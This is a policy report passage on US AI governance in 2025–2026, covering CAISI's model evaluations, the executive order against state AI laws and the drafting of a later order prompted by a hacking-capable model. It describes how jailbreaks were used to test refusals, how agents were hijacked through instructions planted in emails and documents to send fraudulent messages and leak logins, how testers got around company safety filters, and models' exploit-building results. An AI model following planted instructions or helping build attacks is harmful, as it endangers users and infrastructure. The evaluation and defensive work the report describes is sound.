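CAISI's most visible work was evaluating foreign models. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a Wilson Center think tank audit of progress up to 27 August 2026, reports that CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With its British counterpart, it also published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. The new agreements of May 2026 show that CAISI also continued to work with American developers. NIST produced a first draft on data centers that analyzed threats and offered basic recommendations.

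Trump gave part of the plan's work on protecting developers to agencies other than CAISI. In the June 2026 memorandum, he told the Departments of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form security partnerships with willing companies. The Wilson Center's written review describes no result for the hackathon, the twice-yearly meetings or the guidelines for agencies, though some of this work could have been done without a public announcement.

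Across the whole plan, the Wilson Center counted seven recommendations with a completed public output, 54 partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that it could not verify from public sources. It also found no public evidence of how agencies used CAISI's evaluations when they bought software or protected infrastructure. For oversight, this gap is more serious than a missing hackathon, because even a thorough evaluation can have no effect on decisions.

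### The December 2025 order on state laws

State legislatures had meanwhile been passing their own AI laws. The White House took a fairly mild position on them in the Action Plan. It wanted to withhold federal AI funding from states with burdensome rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

Trump took a harder line on 11 December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Several attempts to get a ban on state AI regulation through Congress had already failed, according to MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*. Trump wanted to preempt state laws, meaning to override them with federal law. Congress can do this by statute, and federal agencies sometimes can through regulations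 that Congress has authorized. A president cannot do it by signing an order, so Trump told federal officials to use their existing powers.

The most direct way to challenge state AI laws was to sue. Trump told the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job was to challenge those laws. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal regulations, or was otherwise unlawful. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. It drew on the Justice Department's Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, and was to consult David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

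Trump also used federal funding to pressure states. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list were to lose certain leftover funds from a federal program that expands high-speed internet access, to the extent that federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider whether they could award grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding promise not to enforce one while they received the money.

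Two independent commissions also had tasks. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The theory behind the Trade Commission's task is that some state laws require deception, and that the federal ban on deception overrides them. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default, and a state anti-discrimination law leads the bank to adjust the scores so that it does not reject one group far more often than another. On the administration's view, the adjusted scores are no longer truthful, so the state is requiring the bank to deceive. A state could answer that a prediction is not a statement of fact,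 and that a bank that openly explains its scoring deceives nobody. The commission can publish its opinion, but a court would have to decide whether the federal statute displaces the state one.

The only state law Trump singled out in the order was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to produce false results. That law concerns fair treatment and has little to do with whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon. But the order could also reach safety laws, because it required Commerce to identify laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

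The order's exceptions, in section 8, applied only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. That draft could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law in the meantime. Some accounts suggested broader exceptions. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's summary, described child-safety protections as "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts".

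Most of this program was late. Three items due on 11 March 2026, including Commerce's list and the Trade Commission's statement, had not appeared by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The law firm Proskauer also found no public list and no notice on the internet funds. The missing list delayed other steps, because the Communications Commission's 90 days began only when Commerce published the list, and the funding penalty applied only to laws on it. The task force could sue without the list, although lawyers at Baker Botts expected Commerce to identify the laws first.

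### The proposals to Congress

In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, requesting a national standard that would preempt some state AI laws but leave states their powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. The framework, which placed no requirements on states, also covered censorship, workforce training and the effects of data centers on nearby communities.

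Six days after the December order, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would have barred agencies from spending federal money to carry out the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). He also offered the bill as an amendment to a spending bill.

In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill on AI regulation. It would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and, in exchange, required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That month the White House was negotiating with Congress to combine limits on state laws with support for child online safety legislation.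 Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that those talks had produced no agreement or bill text by 12 June.

### Contesting state rules before a federal standard existed

Trump argued that the country could not wait for Congress to act. At the signing, he said that either the United States or China would win the AI race, and that needing 50 approvals from 50 states would make success impossible. In the order, he added that differing state rules are hardest on start-ups, which have fewer lawyers to keep track of them, and that some states in effect regulate business outside their borders. Sacks said the order would give federal officials tools to push back against the most excessive state rules.

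Complying with many different laws does cost companies money, and at least 38 states had AI laws of some kind by January 2026. But Trump's remark about approvals fits power plants and data centers, which he was also discussing, better than it fits most state AI laws. A law requiring a chatbot to identify itself adds work for a company but does not let state officials block the product. Most AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 dealt with harms such as deepfakes and undisclosed chatbots, according to Brookings Institution research cited by CBS News. The start-up argument is also weaker for frontier safety laws, because their main duties fall on the largest developers.

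Those frontier laws mattered more after Biden's reporting scheme ended. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's, which has many of the same requirements, was to follow on 1 January 2027, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. No federal rule required either. If the task force had persuaded a court to strike down such a law before Congress passed a replacement, developers could again have decided for themselves what to disclose. The federal disclosure standard could have replaced the lost requirements, but work on it was on hold until Commerce produced its list.

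The critics' case is weaker on federal reporting than on state law, because officials were still building the federal reporting system when it ended in January 2025. California's law, by contrast, was already in force when the Justice Department set up its task force.

Critics also denied that the president had the authority. Markey called the order an "illegal power grab" and predicted that courts would strike it down. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, said that without action by Congress the president had no authority to challenge state AI laws or to punish states for passing them, and promised to fight any loss of funds in court. The critics have a strong point about the funds, because Congress sets the terms of federal grants. Weiser goes too far on lawsuits, since the Justice Department can ask a court to rule that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute,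 though it cannot win by pointing to the president's policy. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airline deregulation, where Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes.

State AI laws therefore stayed in force unless a court or Congress intervened, and companies had to keep obeying laws that the federal government was threatening to challenge. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) described this situation. A developer could spend money complying with a rule that might soon disappear, or delay and risk a penalty if the rule survived. Legislators were largely undeterred, and when the March deadline arrived, dozens of states, including California, New York and Florida, were moving ahead with new AI policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Big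 Deadline* (2026).

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Congress had not passed one by late October.

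## What the institute tested and published, 2024 to mid-2026

While federal and state officials fought over who could regulate AI, the Commerce Department's testing body kept evaluating models and published some of the results. It began in late 2024 with two American models, which it and Britain's AI Safety Institute tested before release. From September 2025 it published evaluations of Chinese models, all of which had already been released.

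### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first joint test by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. Before the release, the institutes ran separate tests over a limited period and gave Anthropic their initial findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They tested the model on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. They compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were already available.

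For biology, the American institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) with 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical research. Models already did about as well as experts on many textbook-style tests, so small gains on those tests would have revealed little. Without outside tools, Claude did much worse than PhD-level biologists in every category except reading tables from research papers. With software tools, it beat both the biologists and the other models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

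*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "alarming questions" in the biology and safeguard results. That description goes further than the published evidence on biology. Working with DNA sequences is a routine research skill, and the test questions did not measure whether Claude could help someone make a pathogen.

The second joint test, in December 2024, covered OpenAI's o1 in the same areas except safeguards. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the early version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools. To compensate, staff adjusted their own software, which turned the model into an "agent" that works through a task in steps. The software sent o1 a task and a list of tools, then repeatedly ran o1's proposed command on an isolated computer and returned the output until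 o1 finished or ran out of steps.

The American cyber test used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which contestants break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 18 challenges (45 percent) at least once, while the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent). The institutes' formula gives o1's score a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a lead of four challenges is weak evidence that o1 was better. The evidence is somewhat stronger than that error suggests because the models attempted the same challenges.

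In the British cyber test, by contrast, o1 solved 79 percent of the tasks that experts rated as suitable for a technical person without security training, while the best comparison model solved 90 percent. Both solved 46 percent of the tasks at the next level of difficulty. Cyber specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the American test and gave opinions on how realistic its challenges were.

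These scores were soon out of date. Within a year CAISI reported 73.5 percent on Cybench for OpenAI's GPT-5, though not necessarily under the same test conditions. Even in 2024 the institutes thought their results might understate what the models could do, because they had little time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether either model was safe to release.

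In October and November 2024 the two institutes and their Singaporean counterpart also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages. According to NIST, the partners wanted to learn how to test a model together and accepted that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had requested. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

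The gap between DeepSeek's models and the American ones depended heavily on the kind of task. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On Cybench, which tests breaking into software over many steps, V3.1 scored 40.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5.

The larger differences were in security. CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. According to iHLS, a security news site, DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones in a test of 190 questions on Chinese history and politics.

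In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics. The improvement looks larger on some tests. Kimi matched V3.1 on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, which uses real software flaws, it scored 50.5 percent against V3.1's 36.7. In one mathematics contest it scored 93.1 percent, slightly above GPT-5. CAISI also found that Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 percent in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

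### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put it only about two months behind, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The difference came mainly from the choice of tests.

CAISI chose its nine benchmarks, which covered five subjects, before it saw the results, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek's V4 did badly. Two of them contained tasks that were unlikely to be in V4's training data, since a model trained on the answers can score well from memory. One was PortBench, a private test written by CAISI in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was an unpublished set of abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

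V4 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISI needed no cooperation from DeepSeek. Staff ran it on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings and checked their setup by reproducing one of the scores DeepSeek had reported. They also controlled the agent software and the amount of text the models could process on each task, so that one model would not score higher just by working longer.

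They then calculated the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 (partly estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
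| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | No result | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

To combine these results into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

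1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, giving each subject equal weight. It then expressed ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

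On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5, which is 460 points ahead, has odds of 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, which is a 93 percent chance. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead and has a 76 percent chance. The estimate of the lag comes from comparing V4 with GPT-5, which had a similar score and which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

In the table, V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and comes within a point of it on another. It falls well behind only on the cyber challenges, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. If each subject counts equally, those three benchmarks carry half the weight, because cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each. A different choice of subjects could have produced a noticeably shorter or longer lag.

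CAISI's estimate is still more convincing than DeepSeek's, because CAISI chose its tasks in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. The cyber score is the weakest part, since CAISI ran V4 on only some of the cyber challenges and estimated the rest. The eight-month lag is also an average, with almost no lag in mathematics and a long one in rewriting large programs. The evaluation did not cover safeguards, so the lag does not measure how safe the model is.

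### Attack skills in open-weight models

In July 2026 CAISI published two evaluations that examined cyberattacks more closely. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered an open-weight model from another Chinese developer. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall ability matched an American model released six months earlier, but its cyber ability matched Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

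CAISI used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model receives a flawed version of the software and the fix, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 percent of the milestones, compared with 38.1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards turned off.

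Six days after that assessment appeared, the American and British institutes published a joint one of Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2's score changed to 24 percent in this assessment, which shows that small differences between such scores mean little. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

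The institutes also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29, but Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended network on its own if someone first gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so attacks on a real company would probably succeed less often.

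For oversight, that single success is more worrying than the average score, because an attacker with cheap access to a model can keep trying. The models' safeguards offered little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten requests to build a working attack that didn't state a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within four days of the assessment. Once weights are public, users who run the model themselves can remove its safeguards, and the government cannot recall the copies.

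### Hijacking AI agents

The institute has also studied agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that someone else has planted in the material it reads. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarize the day's email, and one message might contain hidden instructions to send out the employee's passwords.

In the September 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. The ratio alone does not establish how often either group failed, so the failures could be rare or common.

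CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment gave more detail about its method. Its private test, HijackEval, hid attacks in made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, and used four malicious tasks. For each combination of task and hiding place, staff tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set, chose the one that worked best against the model, and measured how often it succeeded on new examples. This is harder and more realistic than trying one standard attack on every model, because real attackers would also choose whatever worked.

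None of the published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept rewriting its attacks to suit each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed-weight models. The automated test used only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence for the ranking. But it does show why resisting every published attack doesn't prove that a model is secure.

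### Objections to the comparisons

The political presentation of CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models drew attention from the start. In the NIST announcement, Lutnick described the first one as comparing "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* repeated the phrase "adversary AI". CAISI's political test counted only Communist Party narratives, so it could not detect whether a model favored any other government's views.

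Later results suggest that the politics affected CAISI's presentation more than its measurements, because the agency also published findings that favored Chinese models. In 2025 the American model that CAISI chose for its cost comparison did the same work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. By May 2026 CAISI had found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026 it also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

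The choice of comparison models is a more serious problem, especially for comparing cost. CAISI matched models by ability rather than size, which makes sense for a buyer who cares about results. In 2026 it excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison covered only tasks that both models solved, so it could show which model was cheaper for work that both could do, but not what a buyer would spend on harder work, where one model might fail and need several attempts.

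The safeguard comparisons have a similar difficulty. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models with no added filters, which it said is how an open-weight model runs when someone downloads it. That reasoning holds for a company deciding which model to install on its own servers. But CAISI did not test the Chinese developers' own online services, and it acknowledged that the results there could be quite different.

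Small choices in the set-up also change scores. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 percent worse in mathematics without a prompt that its developer recommended, and CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI published enough about its methods for outsiders to notice these differences, but they cannot repeat or check its private tests because CAISI keeps the tasks secret to keep them out of training data.

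### Agreements and fixes by mid-2026

CAISI could download Chinese models without an agreement, but it needed the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated both to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. The five developers with agreements did not include Meta, whose Llama model the institute had helped to test in 2024.

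The agreements allow testing before and after release, as well as joint research, and specialists from other agencies may take part. NIST said in the May announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The institute had published full reports on only two American models it tested before release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. There are reasonable grounds for keeping some results private, since a detailed report could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. But withholding them leaves the public with much more information about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones, which the later reports use mostly for comparison.

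The clearest evidence that the testing made a product safer comes from OpenAI. In July 2025 CAISI's staff looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for its user. They found two new flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At first they thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

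CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it did this security testing on the released version, so the fix protected existing customers and did not affect the launch. OpenAI also describes more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, but those came from the British institute, not CAISI.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes changes the company made before and after release. Anthropic let the two institutes attack several versions of the filters that block harmful requests to its models, and gave them unprotected models, internal documents and the filters' live scores. The testers found several ways around the filters. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one attack. It credited the two institutes jointly, so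 it is unclear which discoveries were CAISI's.

Both companies have an interest in looking cooperative, but their accounts are fairly credible because each admitted to defects in its own products and OpenAI gave details that CAISI could have disputed. Neither reported delaying, limiting or canceling a release because of CAISI's findings.

All the documented repairs came from open-ended attempts to break a product, with the developer's engineers ready to respond. No documented repairs came from the benchmark comparisons, whose most likely use is helping buyers choose between models. CAISI moved toward that use by signing a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI when agencies buy it, according to NIST.

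## April to June 2026: how Executive Order 14409 was drafted and what it says

### Why Mythos changed the administration's position

When CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May 2026, the White House was already considering a larger federal role because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April but decided not to release to the public. Anthropic claimed that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. Mythos could also combine several flaws in one attack, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Attackers often need several flaws because a single one seldom gets them through all of modern software's layers of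 protection.

Human experts could already find and exploit such flaws. Mythos worked faster, and some of the flaws it found in widely used software were decades old, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws in their own code. But a patch protects only those who install it, and a rural hospital may take months to do so, while an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it. A few weeks' head start therefore helps defenders, and both Anthropic's handling of Mythos and Trump's later order are based on that reasoning. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of vetted companies for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*.

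On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury building to warn them about Mythos and models like it. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that Anthropic had also been discussing with the government how the model could be used in attack and defense.

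The claim about every major operating system and browser was Anthropic's own, though CAISI's browser tests in July gave it some support. By early May officials also had to worry about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That made it hard to rely on one company's caution, because if a competitor could catch up in about a month, holding Mythos back gave defenders only that long to prepare.

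Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms at the time. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Axios reported that by late April the White House was writing guidance to let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models.

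### From drug-style approval to a cancelled signing

On 4 May the New York Times reported that Trump was considering an order to create an AI working group, and that one proposal included a government review of new models. Officials had already described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block them.

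Two days later Hassett went much further, telling Fox Business that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only after being "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. A company cannot legally sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and works. The equivalent for AI would be a licensing scheme. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that the administration had done "a 180". CAISI was then a candidate for the role of reviewer, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

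By 20 May the plan had shrunk to a voluntary one. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported that companies would share models with the government 90 days before release and give some critical infrastructure operators early access. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) cited sources who said the draft put off deciding what should happen if testers found a problem with a model. The signed order does not settle this either.

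The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

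The rest of the story depends on unnamed sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in late March, according to Fortune (2026). One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributed the second remark to Sacks, which Axios had not done. Semafor reported that Musk and the others succeeded by winning over officials in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council, which Hassett directed.

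The published accounts give Sacks's reasons in more detail than Musk's or Zuckerberg's. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. The first point was true of the five companies with CAISI agreements, including Musk's xAI, which had signed 16 days earlier. But companies that already shared their models with the government had less to fear from an order asking them to do so. Gizmodo also relayed a more mundane explanation from Politico, that the top executives could not all attend and planned to send deputies, and both explanations could be true.

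OpenAI supported the order, according to a source who spoke to Semafor, and Bessent reportedly led or belonged to a group inside the administration that wanted Trump to sign it. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought opponents of the order had worked against their own interests. They expected that without it, officials would still get access to models, but through private conversations and on terms that varied by case. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had called that arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein also expected that after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under pressure would write much harsher rules in a hurry.

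### What changed before the signature

Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. He signed it in private, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the text as nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May.

Apart from minor wording edits, the Federal Register text differs from the leaked draft in two places. Trump cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. He also changed whom the agencies were to consult, from the director of NIST in the May draft to the Secretary of Commerce "through" that director in the June text. This change gave the secretary a formal role but gave NIST no extra power.

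The licensing clause is identical in both texts. Some coverage, such as The Washington Times (2026) and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), could leave readers thinking that Trump added it in June to satisfy the industry.

Sacks now supported the order. In a post quoted by the conservative site NewsBusters in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible for a company that already spends a month on its own final tests, since government testers can work at the same time, but less so for one that wants to get a finished model to outside defenders immediately.

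Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a harsher view of the cut from 90 days to 30 in *Oversight by Invitation*, a law-firm commentary. They argued that if the 90 days had been important for safety work, the administration would have been giving up two-thirds of that work, and they inferred that officials saw the period more as a burden on competitiveness than as a safeguard. The inference is a little too quick, because it depends on what the government meant to do with the time. Thirty days may be enough to measure how well a model can hack, but using the model to find flaws in hospital software and get them repaired could easily take longer. Trump did not specify either purpose for the access period.

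### The cybersecurity tasks

Most of the order deals with the computers of the government and critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service calculated that tasks with a 30-day deadline were due on 2 July and those with a 60-day deadline on 1 August.

| Task | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
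| Prioritize the defense of the Defense Department's systems | Secretary of Defense | 2 July |
| Issue binding directives and guidance for civilian agencies, expand AI-based defensive tools and widen access to them | CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
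| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Develop the classified benchmarks and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |

Some of these tasks are vague. An official can "prioritize" the defense of a network by signing a memo, and the order gives outsiders no way to tell whether the network became safer. CISA's task is more concrete, since civilian agencies have to obey its directives. CISA also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The government had little to build on for hiring. The Tech Force, launched in December to recruit cyber talent, had hired only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One.

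The clearinghouse was a response to the speed of the new models. Scanning a large program with a model may turn up hundreds of possible flaws, some of which will be false alarms. Two companies may unknowingly scan the same program while nobody scans a less popular one. Under the order, the clearinghouse would coordinate who scans what, confirm which flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches. Companies and infrastructure operators would join voluntarily.

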